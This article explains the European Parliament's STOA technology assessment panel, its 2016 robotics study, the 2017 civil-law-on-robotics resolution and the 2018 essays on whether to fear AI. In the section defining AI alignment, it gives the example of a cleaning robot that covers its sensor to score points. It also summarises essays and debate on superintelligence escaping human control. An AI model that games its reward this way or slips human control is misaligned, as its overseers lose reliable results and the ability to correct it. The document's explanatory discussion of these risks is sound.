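# The European Parliament's technology assessments of AI and the 2018 essays on whether to fear it

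## What is parliamentary technology assessment, and how does the European Parliament carry it out?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, carried out to inform political decisions. Parliamentary technology assessment does this for members of a parliament, most of whom are not scientists but have to vote on matters such as genome editing, mobile networks or artificial intelligence (AI). The European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union, has had its own technology assessment body since 1987. It is called STOA, and it is a panel of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that commissions studies from outside experts. In March 2018 STOA published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection of four opinion pieces with differing views on the long-term future of AI.

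Scholars define technology assessment more broadly than politicians tend to. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) adopts a definition of it as "a scientific, interactive and communicative process" that helps to form public and political opinion. The scientific part is analysis, which uses desk research and interviews to set out the state of a technology, the social issues it raises and the options for policy. Some bodies also hold meetings with interest groups or ordinary citizens, and some try to stimulate public debate through the press or technology festivals, but analysis is always the basis. Assessors have to believe, or at least hope, that people can anticipate what a technology will do. This is easier with a 5G mast than with a machine that does not yet exist, so for long horizons they often turn to foresight, which explores several possible futures in a structured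 way instead of predicting one.

### Why parliaments have their own assessors

The US Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. According to Ganzevles and colleagues, it was the first such body in the world and the largest, with a budget of over $22 million a year and 190 staff, about 120 of them researchers. An average European counterpart is ten to fifteen times smaller. Congress closed the office in 1995, after a new Republican majority had attacked it as wasteful, but by then several European parliaments had copied the idea and adapted it to their own needs.

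A parliament that relies on government ministries to learn what a new technology is likely to do is poorly placed to check those ministries. Europe's parliamentary technology assessment bodies share a network, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). EPTA's *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment Network* describes the overarching idea behind these bodies as the wish to strengthen parliaments in the political arena. In *The STOA Programme of the European Parliament*, Wennrich, a member of STOA's staff, puts more weight on understanding, writing that some parliamentarians saw they were making scientific and technical choices without grasping the social, economic and environmental sides well enough.

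### The panel

STOA goes back to a report by the German MEP Rolf Linkohr, which the Parliament adopted in October 1985. Linkohr argued, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, that only an "autonomous technology assessment office" could meet the needs of the committees and political groups. STOA opened in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot project. In September 1988 the Bureau, the Parliament's governing body of president and vice-presidents, made it permanent on condition that it serve all the standing committees. STOA originally stood for Science and Technology Options Assessment. In October 2018 it became the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology but kept the abbreviation, so the four essays on AI date from the last months of the old name.

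The panel had 15 members from six committees until 2015, then 24 from eight, which was its size when the essays came out. Kuljanic and Millar (2019) count 25 in October 2019. The panel's rules, the European Parliament's *STOA-reglement* (2019), provide for 27 in the version that the Bureau amended in early 2020. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, a directory entry last updated in June 2026, lists 28 members from twelve committees, so the panel may have grown again.

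Under the 2020 rules, the committee on industry, research and energy appoints six of STOA's 27 members. Five other committees (employment, environment, internal market, transport and agriculture) appoint three each. Five more appoint one each, including the committees on legal affairs and on civil liberties, which handle much of the Parliament's legislation on AI. The remaining seat goes to the vice-president of the Parliament who is responsible for STOA.

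Members serve for two and a half years and can serve again. They elect a chair and two vice-chairs, who prepare the meetings with the responsible vice-president. *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024) reported in October 2024 that Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, had been re-elected chair. Any MEP may attend the panel's meetings and anyone may watch them online, but only panel members vote.

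### From proposal to publication

Any member or body of the Parliament can propose a project. The panel judges the proposal on four criteria: its relevance to the Parliament's work, its scientific and technological character, its strategic importance and fit with the panel's priorities, and the scientific information available on the subject. The panel can consult outside scientists before deciding whether to accept the proposal, change it, merge it with another or turn it down. If the panel approves a study against the vote of the responsible vice-president, the Parliament's Bureau must also consent. Most decisions are more routine. In January 2024, for example, the panel discussed and approved a proposal by the Italian MEP Patrizia Toia for a foresight study on the EU's next research programme (STOA, 2024).

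AI was not among the panel's five priorities in January 2017, which covered transport and energy, natural resources, the internet, health and the life sciences, and science policy. By February 2020, "Artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies" was first on the list, according to STOA's *History and mission*. The panel had set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence two months earlier to produce studies and hold events. The 2018 collection therefore came out before AI had an established place in the panel's programme. In November 2026, MEPs called for an "AI observatory" within the Parliament in a resolution that passed by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

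Once the panel has approved a project, the work passes to the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. The unit manages the project, and one or more panel members oversee it. Outside experts usually write the study under contract, according to EPTA's *European Parliament*. They may be institutes, universities, consultancies or individual researchers. The Parliament usually holds an open call for tenders and awards framework contracts to contractors who can draw on scientific institutes in several member states. The contractor has to analyse the science, identify scenarios and policy options, and present the results in terms lay people can follow. Up to 15% of the price may go on publicity. The Parliament can also sign a separate contract for a single piece of work.

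The contractor reports interim results to the panel and then delivers a final report. STOA's staff arrange for the authors to present their findings to the panel and any interested committees. The panel may ask independent scientists to review the study. It may delay publication until it receives their review, and may decide not to publish if the review is negative. Otherwise the study appears on the Parliament's website.

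This last stage caused a row in 2023. STOA had commissioned a study on pharmaceutical innovation and access to medicines while the Parliament was debating a reform of EU pharmaceutical law. Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023) reports that the authors presented their study to the panel on 19 October. A week later the European drug industry's federation sent comments to the secretariat, to Ehler and to Pernille Weiss, a panel member who was also steering part of the reform through the Parliament. The study went online on 27 October and was taken down three days later. The secretariat blamed a clerical error, saying the study had been published before the authors could answer questions from Weiss and Ehler, mostly about method and evidence. On 23 November it published the final version, with an added question-and-answer section.

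Several members objected that the rules allowed a delay only for a peer review, and nobody had asked for one. One of them, Maria Manuel Leitão Marques, warned that any member who disliked a study's conclusions could now hold it up. The panel endorsed new guidelines on conducting and publishing studies in January 2024. The affair did not involve AI, but it is relevant to any STOA publication because the authors, though independent, work for politicians who have a stake in the findings.

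It is hard to establish how much MEPs use the results. EPTA concedes that legislation seldom quotes studies and that policymakers consult many sources at once. In a survey in early 2014, the panel's members called STOA a credible source but thought the quality of its information and the format of its products could be improved, and they wanted it to be better known among other MEPs. Filote and Furman are much more confident, crediting the panel with a crucial role in shaping the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. However, their account was written in-house and does not link any provision of the Act to any study.

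### Document types and the disclaimer

STOA's *AI Repository* (2021) lists 39 publications on AI and related subjects that the Parliament's research service released between June 2016 and January 2021. STOA produced 25 of them, in four formats.

- A study is a full-length report, usually by outside contractors and often with policy options. There are ten, the earliest being *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* from June 2016.
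- An in-depth analysis is generally shorter and less tied to the procedure of a full assessment. The list has only one from STOA, the 2018 collection.
- A briefing introduces a subject in a few pages. STOA published three in March 2019, including *How artificial intelligence works*.
- An "At a glance" note fits on a single sheet. STOA gives these notes titles that begin with "What if", as in *What if artificial intelligence made work obsolete?* There are eleven.

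When someone cites "a European Parliament report" on AI, it matters which kind of publication they mean. It could be a study with a literature review and worked-out policy options, a single sheet of speculation, or one of the four 2018 essays, which EPRS itself describes as opinion pieces.

None of these formats expresses the Parliament's position. STOA's publications carry a notice that their authors are solely responsible for the content and that the opinions in them should not be taken as an official view. Under the Parliament's rules, MEPs neither approve nor vote on the results of a STOA study, so the results need not reflect what the majority thinks. One author called superintelligence a myth, for example, but that is not the Parliament's position. The same rule lets the panel publish four authors who contradict one another without deciding which of them is right.

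### Other ways to organise it

STOA was one of the six founding members of the EPTA network in 1990. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* credits the initiative to Lord Kennet, who then chaired the advisory board of Britain's parliamentary science office. The other founders were that office and its counterparts in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. A full member must serve a parliament in Europe, work on technology assessment or a closely related activity, and have its own budget and secretariat. EPTA's *Organisational rules* list 12 full members and 11 associates, though the numbers differ across the network's own pages. The associates include bodies in the United States, Japan, Korea and Chile. Members exchange results, and three or more of them can start a joint project.

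Parliamentary technology assessment bodies differ a great deal. In *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices*, Nentwich compared 15 of them on points including the role of members of parliament, whether the body sits inside or outside parliament, who funds it and who chooses its topics. For the assessment of AI, it is useful to distinguish three arrangements.

At STOA, a panel of members of the European Parliament chooses the questions and commissions outside authors, who answer them in their own names. Some parliaments instead have a permanent expert office whose professional staff produce or manage the analysis, such as Germany's TAB (the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag) and POST, the science office of the UK Parliament. The Bundestag also has temporary study commissions (*Enquete-Kommissionen*), in which members of parliament and outside specialists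 sit as equals and write a joint report. France's OPECST, a permanent joint office of deputies and senators, does not fit neatly into any of these models, but it is closest to STOA because parliamentarians run it.

The choice affects what a reader can learn about a disputed subject. Commissioned authors can each argue a case in full, but there is a risk that nobody weighs the cases against each other. An expert office does weigh them, usually in a neutral tone that may hide how sharp the disagreement is. A commission has to negotiate its text, so a claim that half its members think absurd will probably be softened or left out.

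### Four terms

According to EPTA's summary, STOA's briefing *Why artificial intelligence matters* first covers today's AI and then speculative developments "that may never happen". The essays in the 2018 collection disagree mostly about the speculative developments.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can perform the full range of intellectual tasks at about human level or better. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

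Superintelligence is a machine that clearly exceeds humans across the whole range of intellectual abilities.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition excludes a disaster that kills millions of people if civilisation recovers.

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. This is hard because a system pursues the goal its designers gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its sensor detects no dust can earn them by covering the sensor.

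## How did the 2016 study of cyber-physical systems look ahead to 2050?

*Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in June 2016, is the earliest study on STOA's list of AI publications. Cyber-physical systems are networked computers, robots and AI that sense and act on the physical world, such as driverless cars, surgical robots and electricity grids that balance themselves. The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs had asked for the study while preparing its recommendations on the civil law of robots, mostly the rules on who pays when a robot does damage.

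Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, who edited the study for STOA, write in *How will robots change our lives?* (2016) that the committee wanted evidence for a working group under Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist. They say the study aimed to examine how the technology might develop up to 2050, so that MEPs could anticipate unintended consequences and ethical concerns. Technopolis Group, a consultancy on research and innovation policy, did most of the work.

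### The three phases

The work began with a "technical horizon scan", a survey of where the technology was heading. Specialists wrote briefing papers on seven areas:

- people with disabilities, and daily life
- healthcare
- agriculture and food supply
- manufacturing
- energy and critical infrastructure
- logistics and transport
- community security and safety

The papers covered technical trends and possible social, ethical, economic, environmental, legal and demographic effects. STOA later turned some of them into blog posts for a wider public. *How will robotics applications change the transport of people and goods?* (Van Woensel and Kelly, 2016) drew on the transport paper by Haydn Thompson, a British consultant. *Will autonomous machines make us safer?* (Van Woensel and McCormack, 2016) used the security paper, Henshaw and van Barneveld's *CPS for community security and safety* (2016).

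In the second phase, technical experts and social scientists met to discuss how these trends might affect people. An "envisioning workshop" took place in Brussels on 14 January 2016, according to Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament* (2016), and a scenario workshop followed on 18 February, according to Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament. Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems* (2016). The team was looking for "soft impacts", meaning effects on habits, relationships and values that are hard to measure. For example, a patient's children might visit less often because a care robot is there. A hard impact would be the robot dropping the patient. The team then wrote exploratory scenarios and used them to examine the concerns in more depth.

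In the last phase, "legal backcasting", the team worked back from the concerns in the scenarios of the future to the laws that the EU might have to change. This produced a separate briefing, *Legal and ethical reflections concerning robotics*, for eight of the Parliament's committees: agriculture, employment, internal market, industry, legal affairs, international trade, civil liberties and transport.

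### From a school run to EU law

Van Woensel and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a child to school without an adult. The car is expected to save fuel and time, and to be safer than a human driver. If it has an accident, someone has to be responsible, but the parent was at home, and the manufacturer may have sold a car that worked as designed and has since learned from its own driving.

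The European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) pointed out in the legal briefing that many cars on the road could already sense their surroundings, detect problems and make some decisions for the driver.

The main EU law at issue was the Product Liability Directive of 1985. To get compensation under it, the family would have to prove the damage, a defect in the car and a causal link between the two. In her draft report for the committee, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) argued that the directive would not be enough for machines that learn, because each would respond to its surroundings in ways nobody could foresee.

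Delvaux also thought that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, might need amending. She wanted to simplify the two overlapping sets of rules that determine which country's law applies to a cross-border accident, because they let claimants choose a favourable court. If the car records the child's journeys, data protection law applies too. One short trip therefore concerns at least three committees: legal affairs, transport and civil liberties.

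The resolution that MEPs eventually passed in February 2017 addressed these problems only in part. They called the car industry the sector in most urgent need of common rules, and suggested compulsory insurance for robots that would take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. They also asked for realistic assumptions about how quickly a driver can react when the car unexpectedly hands back control, but a seven-year-old travelling alone could not take over at all.

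### What the method can show

This method suits a parliament because MEPs can amend a directive but can do little with a general unease about robots. A scenario can show that a law depends on an assumption, such as the presence of a driver or a manufacturer's ability to foresee a fault, that a new machine would make false. That gap in the law exists even if the scenario never comes true.

Exploratory scenarios have no probabilities attached, however. An MEP with time for only one problem cannot learn from them whether hacked implants are more urgent than driverless tractors. (Other ways of presenting uncertainty to a parliament have different weaknesses, which a later section compares.)

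Backcasting also tends to filter out, at the last step, concerns that match neither a law nor a committee. According to the study's abstract, which accompanies Henshaw and van Barneveld's paper, not every impact translates easily into legislation. People often dispute whether an effect is harmful, who should answer for it and whether it is a public matter. Soft impacts are the most likely to be lost this way, although the workshops were meant to identify them.

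General AI is not among the study's seven areas. Van Woensel and colleagues discuss accountability, liability, data ownership, privacy and physical safety in their summary of its conclusions, but neither general AI nor humans losing control of machines. The choice of subject partly explains this. A cyber-physical system acts on the world through a vehicle, a robot arm or a power grid, whereas writers on superintelligence usually have in mind software that could do harm without a body. Judging by its seven areas, the study looked ahead to 2050 but dealt mostly with better versions of machines that people already had in 2016. The report it was supposed to inform did raise the survival of the human species, which is a little odd given the study's focus.

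### From the study to the resolution

Delvaux's draft is dated 31 May 2016, shortly before the study came out. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose EU laws, but Article 225 of the EU treaty lets the Parliament ask it for a proposal. Delvaux's report was such a request, so adopting it would not change the law. MEPs adopted it on 16 February 2017. The Parliament's legislative database lists the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, in its entry *Civil law rules on robotics*. Another count in circulation is 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

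STOA's influence on the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is clearest in an annex called the Charter on Robotics. The annex contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" that set out what designers and users may and may not do. For example, designers should build in obvious off switches, and users may not turn a robot into a weapon. In the final text, MEPs cite the study at the top and credit the Scientific Foresight Unit with helping to draw up the charter. Neither acknowledgement is in the draft or in the version that the committee sent to the full Parliament on 27 January 2017, so MEPs added them in the last three weeks before adoption.

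Some of the study's ideas had appeared much earlier. Delvaux's draft already mentions "soft impacts" on human dignity in connection with robots that replace human care. The term comes from the study's second phase, and she probably got it from STOA's team before publication.

Other committees used the study too. Amendments to one committee's opinion, recorded in Parltrack, an independent database of the Parliament's records, cite the study for the estimate that the digital transformation of manufacturing could add €1.25 trillion in value by 2025. The environment and public health committee's draft opinion defined cyber-physical systems almost exactly as the study does.

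Ádám Kósa, a Hungarian MEP, warned that someone might hack an implanted system, switch it off or wipe its memory, endangering the person who depends on it. The warning appears in Parltrack's *58 Amendments of Ádám KÓSA related to 2015/2103(INL)*, and MEPs adopted it nearly word for word. Kósa also thought that switching off an implanted system needed rules as strict as those on euthanasia, but the resolution's paragraphs on human repair and enhancement do not include that.

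STOA usually has weaker evidence than this that MEPs used a study. The evidence is strongest for the charter and for particular phrases, and much weaker for the legal proposals, because Delvaux's working group was developing those at the same time.

### Electronic persons

The best-known idea in Delvaux's draft was that robots might become "electronic persons". It was meant to solve a problem with liability. Under existing law, liability depends on finding a human whose act or omission caused the damage and who could have foreseen it, and with a robot that learns there may be no such human.

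Delvaux asked the Commission to explore six options when it assessed a future law. Five were about insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. The sixth would give "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" a legal status with specific rights and obligations, including making good any damage they caused.

A legal person does not have to be conscious. A company, for example, is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. Alongside the other five options, electronic personality looks largely like a way to give a robot money to compensate the people it harms. A number in an EU register would link each robot to a fund. The manufacturer, programmer, owner, user and customers who paid for the robot's services could all contribute to the fund.

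The draft has a serious weakness here. Under one option, those who paid into the fund would get limited liability, so a victim could claim for property damage only up to the fund's limit. If the fund were too small, the victim, not the manufacturer, would bear the rest of the loss. Delvaux also proposed that the more a robot could learn or act on its own, the less responsible other parties should be. A manufacturer could then have reduced its responsibility by making its robots less predictable.

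Nevejans (2016), a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, argued against legal personality for robots in a study completed that October for a different research department of the Parliament. In committee, Therese Comodini Cachia, who followed the report for the centre-right group, wanted to reduce the proposal to a "possibility". In another amendment, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Therese COMODINI CACHIA related to 2015/2103(INL)*, she relayed the view of robotics researchers and innovators that any liability framework might be premature and could hinder innovation.

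Delvaux seems to have reconsidered. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, she tabled an amendment to this option that begins with a call to update the law once robots are more autonomous than anyone could then reasonably predict. She may have intended this to replace electronic personality altogether, but Parltrack prints deleted and inserted words together without distinguishing them.

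The idea survived in a weaker form. In Parltrack's version of the adopted text, the Commission should explore such a status "in the long run", and electronic persons would be responsible for making good the damage they cause. The text no longer includes the phrase about specific rights and obligations.

MEPs also reversed the rule on autonomy. In the final text, the more a robot can learn or act on its own, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. They added that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human, not a robot. On making robots persons, the European Parliament voted only to ask the Commission to look into the idea, as one option among several and for the distant future.

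The Commission's first reaction was friendly but noncommittal. In a speech at the Parliament, posted as *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), its representative called the committee's initiative timely and said it raised important questions. The EU's later AI Act places obligations on the people and companies that supply and use AI, and does not create electronic persons.

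### The sentence about AI surpassing human intellect

A resolution of the Parliament begins with lettered recitals, which give its reasons, followed by numbered paragraphs, which contain its requests. Delvaux devoted recital I of the draft to the long-term future of AI, but most of that recital had been removed by the time MEPs voted.

| Part of the recital | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
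|---|---|---|
| How certain | "ultimately there is a possibility" | Kept |
| What might happen | AI could surpass human intellectual capacity | Kept |
| When | "within the space of a few decades" | Changed to "in the long-term" |
| On what condition it is dangerous | "if not prepared for" | Cut |
| Danger to control | A challenge to humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" | Cut |
| Danger to self-determination | Perhaps also to its capacity "to be in charge of its own destiny" | Cut |
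| Danger to existence | And to its capacity "to ensure the survival of the species" | Cut |

The draft thus described an existential risk, without using the term, and gave it a rough date. The adopted text mentions only that AI might overtake human intellect and does not indicate whether this would be good or bad.

The Legal Affairs Committee made the cut. The recital was already in its short form in Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the version that left the committee, and the full Parliament did not change it. Delvaux's own amendment replaced "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective", but the way Parltrack prints amendments leaves it unclear whether she also wanted to delete the dangers. In another amendment on Parltrack, a different member proposed keeping a softer warning that AI could threaten human control "at some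 future point" if nobody monitored it closely.

The committee's other changes suggest a general dislike of speculation, though some members may also have found the fear of superintelligence silly. The committee removed the promise in Delvaux's draft of "potential for virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, along with a reference to robots that might one day become self-aware. These cuts fit a text whose practical purpose was to settle who pays for accidents over the next 10 to 15 years.

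MEPs did not fight over superintelligence in the final vote either. Parltrack lists separate roll-call votes on recitals about jobs, the concentration of wealth and legal responsibility, but none on the recital about AI surpassing human intellect. The full Parliament deleted a recital containing a warning that robots might take over much of human work and a proposal to examine taxing the work robots do.

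The committee also strengthened two of the requests. Delvaux's draft had asked the Commission to foster research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, to identify the real risks and opportunities. The committee changed this to research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of robotics and AI. It also added a paragraph calling it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. That paragraph also discusses children and elderly people who become attached to robots, so its drafters were probably thinking more of care robots than of superintelligence. Both changes passed the final vote, as did a request for a structured public dialogue on the consequences of these technologies, to begin as soon as possible.

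## How did the European Parliament come to publish four essays on fearing AI?

Eight months after MEPs adopted the robotics resolution, STOA held a workshop on what AI might mean for humanity in the long run, a subject MEPs had mostly cut from the resolution. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal on STOA's panel, had asked for the workshop. Four of the speakers then wrote the essays in the 2018 collection.

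Giménez Barbat gives her reasons in the foreword to the collection, whose official Spanish edition is *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). Many MEPs had come across odd new expressions such as "electronic personality" in the resolution, possibly for the first time, and she thought that any useful law on AI had to be based on dialogue with experts. She therefore asked the panel to organise a debate on whether people could be optimistic about AI and trust it to benefit society.

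### The workshop

The workshop took place at the Parliament in Brussels on 19 October 2017, under the title "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?" Philip Boucher, who worked in the Scientific Foresight Unit and later managed the publication, announced the programme three days earlier in *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?* (Boucher, 2017). Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for arguing that violence has declined over the long term, would address the first question. Four other speakers would address the second, followed by questions and a general debate.

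Eva Kaili, a Greek Socialist who chaired STOA at the time, opened the event by saying that the EU should lead in thinking about the good and bad sides of new technology. Boucher and Lawrie (2017) report in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* that Pinker then used measurements of human wellbeing to argue that humanity was making progress and had every reason for optimism about the future in general. Such trends are good evidence about the past and about familiar dangers, but much weaker evidence about a machine that nobody has built yet.

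The panelists had reservations about the question. Olle Häggström, a statistician, at first thought "rational optimism" was a contradiction in terms, because he regards both optimism and pessimism as distortions of the evidence. He decided he could accept the phrase if it meant having a well-calibrated view of an uncertain future and acting on the assumption that today's choices may improve it. Häggström (2024) recalled being provoked by how prominently optimism and pessimism featured in the event's framing and marketing. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, wanted to drop both terms and talk about rational risk management. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, said that AI could affect people's lives in many ways and that the task was to shape its development. Only Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, answered the question outright, saying that AI would never have the general intelligence to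 threaten humanity seriously.

In the debate, Pinker agreed with Bentley that the risk from superintelligence was not worth taking seriously, though for different reasons. Bentley told the audience it was "entirely irrational to even conceive" that superintelligence would emerge. Four days later, Häggström (2017) wrote in a blog post, *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, that the event had turned out OK overall, but he wished the speakers had had time to go deeper into the risks of an AI breakthrough.

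In the same post, Häggström complained that Bentley had interrupted, taken as much microphone time as he could and made faces while others were speaking. Häggström was Bentley's main opponent that day, so his account is not neutral. Boucher called the debate "lively".

The day before, Häggström, Pinker and Metzinger had discussed in a taxi whether it is good to be conscious at all, or whether consciousness mostly brings suffering, as Häggström (2017) recounts in *Lidande*, a Swedish blog post on suffering. Häggström suggested that evolution might make people believe life is worth living whatever it is actually like. Pinker thought people could not be wrong about whether they were suffering, and Metzinger had just begun to defend Häggström's idea when the ride ended. Suffering in machines became one of the main concerns of Metzinger's essay.

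### From talks to essays

After the workshop, STOA's staff invited the four panel speakers to refine their talks into position papers. Boucher writes that they gave the speakers "carte blanche" over argument and style. Häggström combined his preparatory notes with parts of his blog post, and by 22 December he reported that his essay had been accepted. Brundage was still revising his in 2018, since he cites a report from that year on the malicious use of AI. He thanks six colleagues for comments on earlier versions, and Häggström thanks one. There is no mention of an outside review. EPRS dates the publication 26 March 2018, just over five months after the workshop.

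The essays are of similar length, seven or eight pages each in the Spanish edition, but they have little else in common.

- Bentley, of University College London, argues in *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that intelligence grows only slowly, through hard problems, new designs and exhaustive testing, so a runaway superintelligence is a fantasy.
- Brundage, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Scaling Up Humanity* that AI could do enormous good if people solve the technical, ethical and political problems that come with it.
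- Häggström, of Chalmers University in Sweden, argues in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence and Rational Optimism* that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, and that this is plausible enough to justify working out how to prevent it.
- Metzinger, of the University of Mainz in Germany, makes 15 recommendations to the EU in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, including bans on research into autonomous offensive weapons and on research that risks creating conscious machines.

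The collection has no joint text, no replies between the authors and no summary of what they agreed on. Häggström came closest to a reply, but he was answering what Pinker and Bentley had said in person. Pinker did not contribute an essay, so the collection contains Häggström's objections to him but not Pinker's own argument.

Bentley did contribute an essay, but by Häggström's account he had offered basically one argument at the workshop, and the essay has several more. Häggström's criticism in the collection therefore does not address Bentley's claims about exhaustive testing or his use of mathematical theorems. Bentley cites Häggström's 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* as an example of the belief that an AI might break loose and become superintelligent, but does not discuss the reasoning behind it.

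Two of the five workshop speakers dismissed the danger of superintelligence, but without Pinker, only one of the four authors in the collection does.

An editor looking for common ground could have found some. Bentley wants rules to stop AI-driven news services from polarising the public, and Metzinger worries about privately owned social media that steer people's political views. Three of the four authors also cite the same 2017 survey of AI researchers. For Brundage and Häggström it shows how widely experts disagree about when AI will match humans, whereas Bentley cites its median forecast, a 50% chance within 45 years that AI will outperform humans at every task, as one more prediction that will turn out wrong. A reader has to notice this unaided. (A later section discusses whether such a format serves a parliament well.)

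### Two ways of introducing the essays

The foreword and the introduction prepare readers for the essays quite differently. In the foreword, Giménez Barbat, a politician, argues that legislators must resist the temptation to make laws about problems that do not exist. She thinks people have an ancestral tendency to pessimism, which makes them see things as worse than they are and oppose technological progress on principle. One of the resulting fears, in her view, is that a superintelligence will inevitably turn against humanity. After summarising Bentley's view that the existential threat is a myth, she adds that the belief in robots wanting to rule the world is pure science fiction.

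Her advice about legislation is sensible, but the authors disagreed about whether this particular problem exists. Metzinger, for example, asks for a ban on research that might create conscious machines, though he accepts that such machines are probably still quite far off. An MEP who followed the foreword could dismiss his proposal before reading his reasons for it.

Boucher does not take sides in the introduction. He observes that people can argue rationally for a hopeful or a gloomy view of the future depending on what they measure, such as poverty, violence or carbon dioxide. In the English text reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, he writes that if there were a single rational position on AI, it would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear". He also notes that AI already affects readers, for instance through fake news and court algorithms that critics accuse of racial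 bias.

Boucher adds, "No discipline has a monopoly on wisdom." He wants scientists and engineers to help establish what is technically possible, and social scientists to explain how technology develops in society. This is hard to reconcile with Bentley's complaint, at the start of his essay a page later, that the debate rarely includes the people who understand AI best, the computer scientists and engineers who build it. The choice of speakers is also a little hard to reconcile with Boucher's view, because Boucher and Lawrie list sociology among the fields represented, but none of the four panel speakers was a sociologist.

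Boucher's introduction is even-handed partly because he had written most of it before the essays existed. Its first three paragraphs come almost word for word from his announcement of the workshop, and the sentence about a single rational position comes from the report that he and Lawrie published eleven days after the event. He names the essayists and their disciplines but does not describe any of their arguments, so the foreword is the collection's only guide to the essays.

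In *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, Boucher (2018) suggested that such disputes are hard to settle because scholars from different disciplines may start from different assumptions about what exists and how anyone can know it, and they struggle to find a common language. That may explain some disagreements about machine consciousness, but it does not explain the dispute over superintelligence very well, since AI researchers themselves disagree about it. Häggström had made this point on his blog twelve days earlier, naming Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan as leading AI experts who take the danger seriously.

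### How accurate is the foreword?

Giménez Barbat reports Bentley's conclusion correctly but misstates his reasons. She describes AI as mathematical algorithms limited to searching for patterns. Bentley describes hundreds of kinds of highly specialised software, and bases his case on how hard it is to design and test new ones. None of the authors holds the view she calls exaggerated, that a superintelligence will inevitably turn on humanity. Häggström expressly denies that an AI apocalypse is bound to happen.

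She quotes Brundage's remark about the countless malicious uses of AI and keeps his main condition, saying that people can be very optimistic if the conditions he describes are met. But she then writes that AI *will* solve complex problems and *will* take responsibility for certain decisions, and so avoid prejudice and abuse. Brundage states twice that he is not making a prediction. He thinks AI could remove some human bias and corruption from surveillance and government, but he also lists biased algorithms among the ways AI can do harm.

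Häggström's essay is the most poorly represented in Giménez Barbat's foreword. She does not credit him with his main argument, about what a superintelligence would do and why it might be dangerous, and cites him only for a figure from the consultancy McKinsey on the economic value of AI. In the Spanish edition, that figure is wrongly given as $30 billion. Häggström's essay has $50 trillion, for the value that AI and robotics would add worldwide over ten years, and the title of one of his references confirms it. The sum in the foreword is too small by a factor of more than 1,600, and it makes little sense right after a promise that AI will have spectacular economic importance. The translator may have made the mistake, because the Spanish word *billón* means a trillion in English and is easily confused with "billion", but that would not explain why 50 became 30.

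She accurately says that Metzinger identifies some of the most important difficulties with AI and makes practical recommendations to the EU, but she does not say what any of these are. An MEP who read only the foreword would think that one expert had debunked the fears and that the other three were broadly positive about AI.

### Reception

Pinker gave the first endorsement, which is printed on the collection. He called the essays a "superb collection, from real experts" and described many of the hopes and fears about AI as barely grounded in reality. He had been the main speaker at the workshop, so he was not really an outside reviewer. A few days after publication, he tweeted that he especially recommended Bentley's essay because his own new book, *Enlightenment Now*, made similar arguments.

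On 30 March, Häggström (2018) published a much harsher review, *A spectacularly uneven AI report*, in which he wrote that he had perhaps never seen a report of such uneven quality. He rated Brundage's and Metzinger's essays very highly, declined out of modesty to grade his own, and called Bentley's "abysmally bad". He also listed seven objections to Bentley's essay, in effect writing the reply that the collection lacked. Häggström was again judging an opponent, but he gave reasons that readers can check, whereas Pinker's tweet mostly expressed agreement.

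The workshop attracted some attention before the essays came out. On 9 December 2017 Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, linked on Facebook to Häggström's blog post about it and dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse. Within 24 hours the post was the blog's third most-read ever, and most of the new readers came from the United States.

The collection itself left less of a record. A New York University website for practitioners listed it as grey literature in April 2018, using EPRS's summary, and the College of Europe also has an entry for it. Häggström kept writing about the Brussels debate in later posts, mostly to criticise Pinker.

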